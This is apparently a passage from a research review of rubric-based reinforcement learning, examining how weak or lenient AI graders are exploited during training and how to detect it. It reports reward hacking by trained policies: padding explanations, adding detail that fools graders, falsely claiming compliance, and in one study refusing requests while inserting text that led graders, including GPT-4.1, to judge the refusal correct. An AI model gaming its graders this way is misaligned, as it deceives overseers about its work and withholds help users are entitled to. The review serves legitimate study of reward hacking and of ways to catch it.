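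A grader's accuracy on fixed answers didn't predict how useful it would be for training. GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel more often than GPT-4o-mini. Yet the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B wrote such long answers that 97% hit a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. With answers cut off at that limit, it scored 0.208 on a sample of HealthBench, below the untrained model's 0.266. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.296 on the same test. The cut-off exaggerates the damage, because all five policies scored at least 0.296 when the limit was eight times longer. Still, a patient would probably not want the longer answers. Penalising length during training with GPT-4o-mini roughly halved the average answer length and raised the score under the short limit to 0.314.

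Liu and colleagues also combined graders. Averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 that the two achieved alone. For the roughly 5% of answers on which the two ratings were far apart, they then replaced the reward with the group's average. This makes the answer's advantage under GRPO zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. The change raised the score to 0.347. The best combination, which also gave more weight to the more confident grader, reached 0.364. Comparing two imperfect graders can therefore reveal some of their errors, but not the ones they share.

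*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a weak grader, because it used a grader smaller than the model being trained. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions with graders as small as 0.6 billion parameters. The small models were poor at writing verdicts. On a fixed set of answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's macro-F1 against GPT-4o's verdicts was only 0.44. The researchers then froze the model and trained a linear classifier to predict from its internal state whether an answer met a criterion. Macro-F1 rose to 0.84, so the internal state contained much of the relevant information that was missing from the written verdicts.

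The classifier used in training needed 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts on 500 answers, which cost $2.43. The table shows how GPT-4o rated the policy after training with each grader.

| Grader | Policy's rubric score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 |
| 0.6B with classifier | 0.562 |
| 1.7B with classifier | 0.643 |
| 4B with classifier | 0.588 |
| 8B with classifier | 0.506 |
| 8B writing its verdicts | 0.594 |

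The larger classifiers agreed slightly better with GPT-4o on fixed answers but produced worse policies when used for training. Xie and colleagues suggest that these classifiers gave too many answers nearly full marks, which left GRPO with little variation to learn from.

Since GPT-4o supplied both the classifier's training labels and the final scores, the policy could have learned to write answers that GPT-4o in particular scores highly. Two checks make it unlikely that this explains all of the improvement. Members of the research team, who didn't know which model had written which answer, preferred the trained policy's answers on 72 of 100 questions. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond also rose, from 33.5% to 38.8%. The starting model is easy to beat, though, because it had not yet had the usual training to follow instructions.

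GPT-4o, a stronger model, helped, so the 1.7B model doesn't deserve all the credit. But a linear classifier can't learn much chemistry or physics from a few thousand yes-or-no verdicts, so the scientific knowledge must have come mainly from the rubrics and the small model. GPT-4o's verdicts taught the classifier how to read the small model's internal state. Experts could plausibly provide those verdicts instead, since marking 500 answers on seven or eight criteria each is manageable. The 1.7B model's size suggests that it knows less science than the 4B policy, but nobody has shown this.

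### Research plans graded by a copy of the model

Goel and colleagues tested a grader that starts out exactly as capable as the policy, and they asked human experts to judge the result. Their data came from published papers, including 6,872 accepted at machine-learning conferences. The process works as follows:

1. Llama-4-Maverick reads a paper and picks out up to three new insights. For each, it describes the research goal that the paper's authors faced, proposes 15 criteria for a good plan and summarises the paper's solution.
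2. Claude Sonnet 4 cuts the criteria to ten, removing weak and overlapping ones, and selects the best goal from each paper.
3. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the policy, sees only the goal and writes eight plans.
4. A frozen copy of the original policy grades each plan with the criteria and the summarised solution in view. It first lists the plan's weaknesses, because small graders otherwise tended to be too lenient. A criterion counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of the seven general guidelines.
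5. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or has the wrong format. GRPO then updates the policy.

Two other models converted expertise from the papers into criteria for this study, and no human expert wrote a rubric. The grader was no stronger than the policy, but a stronger model with access to the paper helped write the rubric. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) describes a variation in which the latest version of the policy grades the responses, so the grader also changes during training.

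Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each goal, with 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and on 31 of the 33 goals where all three agreed. The average rating rose modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and not every quality improved.

| Question put to the experts | Trained model preferred |
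|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, without needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The experts considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. This is good evidence that models can extract sensible criteria from papers, but it doesn't show how much the rubrics left out.

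The poor result on feasibility came from the grader applying a criterion badly, not from a gap in the rubric. Under one of the seven guidelines, the grader had to check whether a plan was efficient in cost and effort and whether a simpler solution would work equally well. During training, it rated the plans as more and more efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less and less so. The human experts agreed with Claude. Efficiency is hard to judge from the text alone because it depends on which steps a competent researcher could skip.

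The policy also began to exploit the grader more generally. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising but no longer matched Claude Sonnet 4's. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was fooling the grader. After step 140, the grader kept rating the plans as more specific, but Claude did not.

The experts never saw these later plans. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100, which they chose by having Claude Sonnet 4 score plans for a separate set of goals. The 70% preference therefore depended on a stronger model to decide when to stop training, which the frozen copy's own scores did not show. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a developer of the most capable models would have to use human experts to make this decision, because no stronger model would be available. This would be much less work than having experts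 grade every plan, but the method would still need experts to judge finished plans, in addition to written criteria.

Claude is also an imperfect substitute for the experts. When three frontier models, including Claude, compared the same plans, their majority verdict agreed with the experts' consensus only moderately better than chance (kappa 0.30). Such verdicts can show a trend when averaged over many plans, but they can't reliably show which of two plans is better.

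Goel and colleagues examined the parts of their method by training a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B. Some runs included a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original model. Claude Sonnet 4 measured the share of rubric items that the plans satisfied.

| Training of the 4B policy | Items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| 4B grader, with KL penalty, 100 steps | 21.7% |
| Same, but the grader doesn't see the summarised solution | 20.0% |
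| 30B grader, with KL penalty, 200 steps | 23.3% |
| 30B grader, without KL penalty, 200 steps | 29.7% |
| 30B grader, without goal-specific rubrics | 20.9% |
| 30B grader, without general guidelines | 19.8% |

The 4B grader produced most of the improvement that the 30B grader did under the same penalty. The 30B grader added only 1.6 points, even though its run was twice as long. With a rubric, then, a grader only as strong as the policy was nearly as useful as a much stronger one. But the penalty also limits how far the policy can drift towards answers that exploit the grader, and removing it helped much more than changing the grader. Only the 30B grader was used without the penalty. A run with the 4B grader and no penalty would be most likely to show whether a weak grader can be trusted when the policy is free to change.

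The goal-specific rubrics account for about half of the improvement. Without them, the policy still improved from 12.0% to 20.9% with only the general guidelines and the 30B grader's own judgement. Similarly, in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, criteria written without any expert answer produced much of the gain. A weaker grader would presumably depend more on the specific rubrics, but no run has tested this. The measure also favours policies trained with the specific rubrics, because Claude graded the plans against rubrics of the same kind.

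### Source passages and experts' criteria

A grader can also use the document that a rubric came from. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to turn scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a source passage and five to ten weighted criteria. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered without the passage. GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model, graded the answers using the passage and the rubric, and could give partial credit for each criterion.

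The policy's score on new questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, while training it to imitate answers from the same collection of documents raised the score only to 41.8%. GPT-OSS-20B also graded this test, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not have humans check the grades, so they say they can't rule out that the policy learned to exploit the grader. The gains on outside tests are smaller but more trustworthy. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 50.1% to 52.9% on the harder MATH, and from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA Diamond. These results all come from a single training run.

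Bhattarai and colleagues also give a reason why a long rubric makes a noisy grader more usable. If the grader's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total score is the variance for one criterion divided by

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

This comes to 22²/88, or 5.5, for the six positive criteria in the bicarbonate rubric, which have weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 3. So the rubric averages out noise almost as well as six equally weighted criteria would. Errors that the criteria share don't average out, according to the paper.

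In the studies so far, models wrote most of the criteria. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a paper from the investment company Vanguard, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) tried to get as much as possible from a small amount of expert time. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite a user's question into a better search query. Experts marked about 100 rewrites and explained their marks, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's intent, keeping important names and dates, being specific, and being well formed. A frozen model then scored every new rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. The researchers don't name this grader, so we can't tell whether it was stronger than the policy.

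The reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of how high the search engine ranked passages containing the answer. Without any rewriting, the search put such a passage in its top three results for 71.9% of questions. Training on the automatic measure alone left this at 71.9%, and adding the rubric raised it to 74.0%. The gain is small, but a program measured it by checking whether the passages contained the answer, so the result doesn't depend on a model's grading.

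Bansal and colleagues report a larger improvement, of up to 6%, over a simpler reward that only records whether the search succeeded. Two-thirds of that improvement came from making the automatic measure finer, not from the rubric. The simple reward often gives every rewrite in a group the same score. If each of eight rewrites has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The simple reward gave rewrites different scores in only 6.5% of groups, compared with 41.4% for the finer measure and about 44% with the rubric added.

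The study doesn't really test whether criteria can convey specialist knowledge. It used general questions from the Natural Questions dataset, not financial questions, and applied the same four criteria to all of them. In Shan and Shao's terms, these criteria are closer to a constitution than to a rubric for one question.

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), experts wrote a separate rubric of 10 to 40 criteria for each of about 900 tasks, such as planning a schedule or drafting a business document under many constraints. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data. GPT-5-mini graded the answers of a weaker model, Qwen3-4B, during training, and the share of criteria that Qwen3-4B met on new tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen3 model with about 60 times as many parameters met 73.9% without this training.

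The experts also adjusted their criteria to suit the grader. They marked a sample answer by hand and checked that the grader gave the same verdict, then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed and checked that the grader's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader marked "his heart" as a violation, so its author reworded the criterion to define poetic alliteration. Experts also put the correct answers into factual criteria so that the grader didn't have to recall them. Both practices would be at least as useful with a weaker grader. However, the experts tested their criteria only on answers written before training.

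A second experiment trained a much larger policy, the 355-billion-parameter GLM 4.6, on office tasks in a simulated company. GPT-5-mini was again the grader. It was probably much closer in ability to this policy than to the first, though Mehta and colleagues don't compare the two models' abilities. The share of new tasks on which the policy met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The policy also improved on three tests built by other groups. On two of them, its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1% (simulated customer service) and from 18.8% to 25.6% (Toolathlon, a collection of long tasks with software tools). Each of the three tests has its own grading procedure, so the policy must have learned something besides how to satisfy GPT-5-mini.

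### Elicited ability or new skill

Goel and colleagues say their training may be "eliciting" an ability to plan research that the model already had. GRPO makes this plausible because the policy never sees the rubric, and each update only makes some of its own answers more likely than others. A score on ten criteria has eleven possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, of information about an answer. That is enough to rank one plan above another, but not to explain how to design an experiment. The policy can learn a missing fact only if some of its answers happen to state it and those answers receive higher rewards.

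Transfer between subjects supports the same interpretation. According to the jury of frontier models, Goel and colleagues' policy trained on medical goals improved by 15% in relative terms on machine-learning goals and by 17.5% on preprints from eight scientific fields. Its improvement on preprints was larger than that of the policy trained on them. It could hardly have learned so much about machine learning from medical papers, so it more likely got better at habits that help in any field, such as addressing every requirement and checking for alternative explanations. Bhattarai and colleagues likewise expected the benefits of their training to be "behavioral rather than factual".

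Their GPQA result may be a case of this. The original Llama model scored 24.2% on the Diamond set, about the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. It may have had relevant knowledge that it failed to use. The share of Toolathlon tasks that GLM 4.6 solved on all three attempts rose by 8.3 points, from 9.3% to 17.6%, compared with a gain of 6.8 points on single attempts. One would expect this if training mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do.

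Some of the largest gains may be due to the starting model. Liu et al. and Xie et al. both started with Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not had ordinary training as an assistant. On Liu et al.'s HealthBench test, the standard Qwen3-4B, which has had that training, scored 0.307, while the models trained with rubrics scored between 0.296 and 0.339. Much of the improvement from rubrics could therefore be what any competent instruction training would produce.

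Training probably does more than elicit abilities the model already had. Each update starts from the policy the last one produced, so a long run can build up behaviour the original model almost never showed. Comparisons with imitation are inconclusive. When Goel and colleagues trained the 4B model to imitate the summarised solutions, its score fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, which might suggest that practice helps more than examples. But those solutions were vague, and imitation did help Bhattarai and colleagues' policy. A more direct test would be to collect many plans from the original model for each goal and have experts compare the best of them with a single plan from the trained model. If the two were equally good, training would mainly have made the model's best work more common.

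If training mostly elicits what the policy can already do, a weak grader has an easier task. It only has to recognise which of the policy's answers are better, and a rubric can help with that. But this would also limit what the policy can learn from expert criteria. A rubric that specifies 150 mEq of bicarbonate rewards the right dose for one patient. Without learning why that dose is right, a policy may only start recommending smaller doses, which would be wrong for a patient who needs more.

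Training also reinforces flaws that the grader rewards as if they were strengths. In a single training run, Goel and colleagues' policy learned to propose both more thorough experiments and needlessly complicated ones, and the grader rewarded both.

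## Training runs that measure the grader's mistakes

A policy's score can rise during training because its answers get better or because they get better at fooling the grader. To tell the two apart, researchers train the policy against one grader and, at regular intervals, have a more reliable grader score the same answers with the same rubrics. Any gap between the two scores must come from how the graders apply the criteria. This design can't detect when a rubric leaves out something important, because both graders use the same rubric.

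Mahmoud and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, two on about 12,500 medical questions and two on about 19,800 science questions. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini graded one copy, and GPT-OSS-120B, which had applied rubrics more accurately in the tests on fixed answers, graded the other. Every 25 steps, each copy answered 300 held-out questions. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked these answers against the same criteria, but its marks had no effect on training.

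### How much of the new credit is false

A grader's overall error rate mixes the mistakes it made from the start with the ones that training taught the policy to produce. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore look only at criteria that the training grader credits now but did not credit 25 steps earlier. Their exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

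$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,X}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums cover every criterion of every test question. Each criterion has a weight *w*. *N* is 1 if the training grader has newly credited the criterion and 0 if not, and *X* is 1 if all three panel models mark it as unmet and 0 if not. Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel models mark only the one with a weight of 3 as unmet. The rate is 3/10, or 30%. The measure is cautious because a criterion that even one panel model marks as met does not count as false credit.

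| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, most of the new credit in both subjects was false. That alone doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting the grader. Answers vary between checkpoints, so even an unchanging policy would receive some new false credit. The false share of new credit would also rise if the policy stopped improving while the grader kept making mistakes at the same rate.

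The two sets of scores are better evidence. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the medical policy rose until about the end of training. The panel's scores rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Chance variation in the answers would not steadily raise one grader's scores while the other's stayed flat.

HealthBench scores, as graded by GPT-4.1, showed a similar decline. The score of the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say this lost 25% of the gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is about 19%. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

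So by this measure, training with the weaker grader improved the policy overall. The final improvement was about 62% of that achieved with the stronger grader, and stopping at step 200 would have raised this to 77%.

The lower rates for GPT-OSS-120B may partly reflect the panel's mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with human experts about as often as the panel models did, and the panel's unanimous verdicts agreed with the experts no more often than a single member's did. So when the panel rejects a fifth of the new credit that such a grader gives, it isn't obvious which is wrong.

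Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, so they made more real progress, but they gained false credit at a similar rate. The 32-billion-parameter run is the closest of these to a weak-grader experiment, since that policy was probably about as capable as GPT-4o-mini. Exploitation did not get suddenly worse in that run, though a policy well ahead of its grader could still behave differently.

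### Three ways to misread a criterion

Across the four main runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 new credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence explaining the grader's mistake, and a smaller model sorted these explanations into types. The three main types are about equally common. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
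| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Tells the patient to stop taking ibuprofen and explains that it can harm the kidneys | "Stop taking ibuprofen." |
| The grader credits something the answer only implies | 34.6% | States that the patient must not drive after a seizure | "Avoid anything that would be dangerous if you lost consciousness." |
| The answer covers the right topic but not the specific point | 29.4% | Recommends measuring ferritin, a protein that stores iron | "Ask your doctor for a blood test for anaemia." |

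Avoiding these mistakes takes no medical knowledge, because the criterion already specifies what the answer must contain and the grader only has to check whether it is there. But even with expert criteria, a weak grader can fail to apply them strictly. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit for partial answers, although its instructions were to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it was missing.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types of false credit was nearly the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. The policies produced more and more answers that nearly met a criterion, and the graders marked the criterion as met. The policies apparently didn't discover one special trick for getting false credit.

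Splitting compound criteria into separate items might prevent some of the partial-credit mistakes, but grading the existing items one at a time probably wouldn't. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried one-at-a-time grading on the expert-marked medical answers, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

### A signal for when to stop

GPT-4o-mini's own scores never showed that it was time to stop, because they peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run. A panel of frontier models can find the right moment, but it is expensive, and a developer training the most capable model has no better model to put on the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no grader at all, which they call the self-internalization gap. It measures how far the policy's ordinary answers are from the ones it would write if it could see the rubric:

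1. The policy receives a test question together with its rubric and writes ten answers.
2. The same policy calculates how probable each of those answers is, word by word, with the rubric in view.
3. It repeats the calculation with only the question in view.
4. The gap is the second result minus the first, averaged over all the answers.

In symbols, if ℓ is the average log-probability per token,

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{question only}} - \ell_{\text{question and rubric}}\right)$$

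The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view and assigns them lower probability without it. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is then −0.4, so hiding the rubric multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 0.67. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it.

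Within each of the four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap stopped closing or widened again in mid-training, around the time the panel's scores peaked. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter medical policies, the gap was at its best at the same checkpoint as the panel's scores. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, it was at its best 75 steps before the panel's scores peaked. Stopping by this signal gave a panel score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below when stopping where GPT-4o-mini's scores were highest.

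The signal works because the policy is good at following a rubric it can see. The untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when it had the criteria in its instructions, about twice the best score that training against GPT-4o-mini achieved without them. That gives the measurement a fixed, high-quality target. The target would be worse if the rubric required things the policy couldn't do even when told, but nobody has tested this.

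Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training, in place of Claude Sonnet 4, which Goel and colleagues used. Their research-planning policy kept gaining points from its frozen grader after its plans had stopped improving. But the gap doesn't improve the training before the stopping point, and each setting had only one training run.

### An exact checker for every answer

A panel of models makes its own mistakes, so a cleaner experiment would use tasks where a computer can work out the correct score for every answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built such a task in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. The models they train, mostly Qwen3-4B, explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action by a software agent. Each case has ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. There are 124,416 possible cases, few enough for a computer to check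 them all and find the smallest sets of features that settle each decision, whatever the other features are.

A good explanation cites those features and no others. Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to one of the smallest sets, and recall is the largest share of any one set that the explanation covers. The exact score combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

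with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. If three features settle a decision and an explanation cites eight, including those three, its recall is 1, its precision is 3/8 and its score is about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the policy for 150 steps against this exact grader and against several deliberately flawed ones. The exact grader also scored every answer in the background. The policy's starting score was 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

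| Grader used in training | Exact score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Gives credit if the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Gives credit for recall only | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Works from rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
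| Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| A language model reads which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |

The policies trained with the graders in the second and third rows learned to pad their explanations. Neither grader deducts points for irrelevant features, so an explanation that cites nearly every feature gets full marks. In one run, the grader's score for new cases reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. A rubric that lists only things an answer should include has the same weakness.

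The grader that checked only the decision failed in a different way. The policy nearly always got the decision right, so every answer in a group received the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Random misreading did more damage than the theory of random errors suggests. At an error rate of 15% per feature, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misread feature, and the policy was worse after training than before. The damage also depended on the training method, since an earlier version with no limit on the size of each update collapsed to 0.083 at the same error rate.

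The last row is the closest to rubric grading. Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, only had to read which features an explanation cited, and the exact checker supplied the correct ones. Training with Haiku worked about as well as training with the exact grader. This supports the idea that a grader can do well when it is given the knowledge and explicit criteria. But this was a single run, the features came from a fixed list of ten, and Haiku is probably a better reader than the 4-billion-parameter policy it graded.

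The flawed graders' effects were largely predictable before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations of known quality and counted how often each grader preferred the worse of two. This selection error was 50% for the grader that checked only the decision, no better than a coin flip, and 21% for the one in the second row. It was under 5% for the graders with a missing rule or similar features merged, which did little harm. They summarised the results as

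$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where damage is the exact score lost compared with exact grading, *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of training steps on which the answers' rewards differ. The constant β was 1.81 for graders that score too generously and 0.77 for those that score too harshly. A generous grader with a selection error of 0.2, in a run where 55% of steps teach something, would cost about 0.20.

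The researchers got different constants when they repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. The grader in the second row of the table did damage in all ten new runs, though the damage was clearly distinguishable from chance in only seven. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. Generous graders still did more damage than harsh ones for the same selection error. A developer could therefore use such a test to choose between graders, but not to predict how much damage one would do.

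### When the stronger grader is fooled too

Re-scoring with a stronger grader works only if answers that fool the training grader don't also fool the stronger one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale found that some answers can fool both. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of a reference grader, GPT-OSS-120B, on general chat requests, then used these models as graders to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some graders were smaller than the policies they trained, although they had learned to grade from a much stronger model.

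Graders that gave a score without reasoning first failed at every size. The policies ended up with nearly perfect scores from the training grader, while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for them rose and then fell. A larger grader delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter one didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

Policies still learned to exploit the 14-billion-parameter grader when it had a rubric for each request. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the rubrics, and the grader used them both while learning to grade and while training the policy. Before fine-tuning, the rubrics raised the grader's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 0.42 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning, they raised it from 0.88 to 0.90.

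This result is evidence against the hope that a good rubric will protect a weak grader, and it shows again that agreement on fixed answers is a poor guide to how a grader will perform in training. It doesn't test expert criteria, though, because a model wrote the rubrics from the request and some general rules. The grader also gave one overall score instead of checking each item.

Graders that wrote out their reasoning before scoring only appeared to solve the problem. Policies trained with 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning graders kept earning higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B. But when the researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it consistently refused the request and added text that led graders to judge the refusal correct. This also worked on GPT-4.1, the grader for a separate benchmark called Arena-Hard, where the policy beat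 Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. Adding a description of the trick to GPT-OSS-120B's instructions didn't help.

A person would notice this trick at once, but it did not show in the scores. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so it would also miss a trick that fooled even one of the three panel models.

It also took a long time to appear. The policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly, probably because they had found the trick. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs lasted at most 475 steps, and Gunjal and colleagues' lasted 300. Some rubric training that looks safe may have stopped too early to show the problem.

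### Stronger graders and longer reasoning

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B removed most of the false credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, so a stronger grader is the best-supported remedy. Gupta and Joshi list a similar result for code, where the best reward rose from 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader. A stronger grader is not an option for a developer when the model being trained is already the strongest available.

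Evidence from Liu, Yu and colleagues suggests that letting the same grader think for longer may not be enough to get around that. Their reasoning graders had learned by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. Graders that reasoned but had learned only from GPT-OSS-120B's scores agreed with it nearly as often on fixed answers, but policies exploited them just as they exploited the graders that didn't reason. Qwen3 graders that reasoned without any fine-tuning led to very little improvement. Longer reasoning helped, and the best results came from graders that wrote about 980 tokens per answer instead of 40 or 200, but those graders were also imitating the stronger model.

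### Dropping disputed answers

Dropping answers on which two graders disagree doesn't require either grader to be stronger than the policy. Liu, Harrington and colleagues got their best HealthBench result, 0.364, by doing this with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as the graders.

Additional runs in Liu, Harrington and colleagues' paper help explain why this works. In these runs, GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model graded 25,600 answers. The rule dropped about a quarter of them, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped answers. The rule therefore mostly stopped the more lenient grader from rewarding answers that the stricter one had marked down. In one case, the rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the answer argued that overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and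 DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

The experiments suggest that the benefit comes from combining the two graders, rather than mostly from the stricter one. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone reached 0.338. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and DeepSeek only helped decide which answers to drop, the score was 0.342, barely above the 0.339 that GPT-4o-mini reached alone. The full gain required rewards based on both graders' ratings as well as the rule for dropping answers.

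The improvement held when a different model graded the test. GPT-4o-mini had both helped train the policy and graded the test, so the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, grade the same answers. The best pair still came first, scoring 0.355 against 0.332 for DeepSeek-V3.1. On GPQA Diamond, where answers are either right or wrong, the pair led by only 0.412 to 0.406, which is not statistically significant.

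The rule is also sensitive to how large a disagreement it tolerates. In a test with DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the score was 0.314 with no dropping and 0.330 at the best setting. A slightly looser setting gave 0.273, and a much stricter one gave 0.251, below the untrained model's score. Finding the right setting requires a trustworthy test, which a developer without a stronger grader would need experts to provide.

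This method can't catch mistakes that the graders share, and these may be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models made such similar errors that together they were about as informative as two independent judges. The method also discards cases in which only one grader spots a real danger, so the policy is neither rewarded nor penalized for the dangerous answer. All the graders in these experiments were presumably stronger than the policy, so it remains open whether disagreements between two weak graders would reveal their mistakes.

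### Graders that run programs

A grader can check some criteria by calculation instead of by reading. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter grader that can write and run short Python programs. It uses them for criteria such as word limits, required formats and arithmetic, and judges the rest by reading. In one example, the reply had to contain the letter "p" at least 15 times. The program counted 16 in one reply and 13 in the other, so the grader chose correctly every time. A larger grader without tools, given the same criterion, consistently chose the wrong reply.

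Each fixed requirement adds 0 or 1 point to the grader's reward, and the quality ratings together add less than 1 point. An answer that meets more requirements therefore always scores higher than one that meets fewer, even if the second is better written.

Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this program-running grader and, separately, with two 8-billion-parameter graders that had no tools. They tested the trained models on IFEval, a benchmark scored by a program. Before this training, the model followed every instruction in 72.1% of requests. Training with the program-running grader raised this to 76.0%, while training with Rubric-ARM, one of the graders without tools, lowered it to 63.4%. The model trained with Rubric-ARM had learned to claim that its answers met the requirements. It did so explicitly in 56 of 541 answers, compared with one before training. When false, such a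 claim may sway a grader that only reads the answer, but it doesn't affect a check such as a program's word count.

The tools may not explain the whole difference. The other grader without tools, Rubric-RM, raised the IFEval result to 75.0%, and the policy trained with it made such a claim only once. The graders also used different rubrics, and both graders without tools compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them individually.

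A program's result is just as reliable when the policy is more capable than the grader, so this remedy doesn't require a stronger model, provided the grader writes the right program. Liu and Wang's grader learned to do this from a much stronger one, but experts could write the checks themselves when they write the rubric. However, few of the criteria experts care about are calculations. In the bicarbonate example, a program could check that 40 × 65 × 0.3 is 780, but not whether the answer properly explains why giving the full amount is dangerous.

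### Checks that rely on experts

Experts can also test the grader for mistakes directly. They could write or mark pairs of answers of known quality, as Arunkumar and colleagues did by computer, and reject any grader that too often prefers the worse answer. The pairs should include padded answers, near misses and false claims of compliance, since ordinary answers rarely contain what a policy learns to exploit. If two graders do equally well, the results on generous and harsh graders favour the stricter grader.

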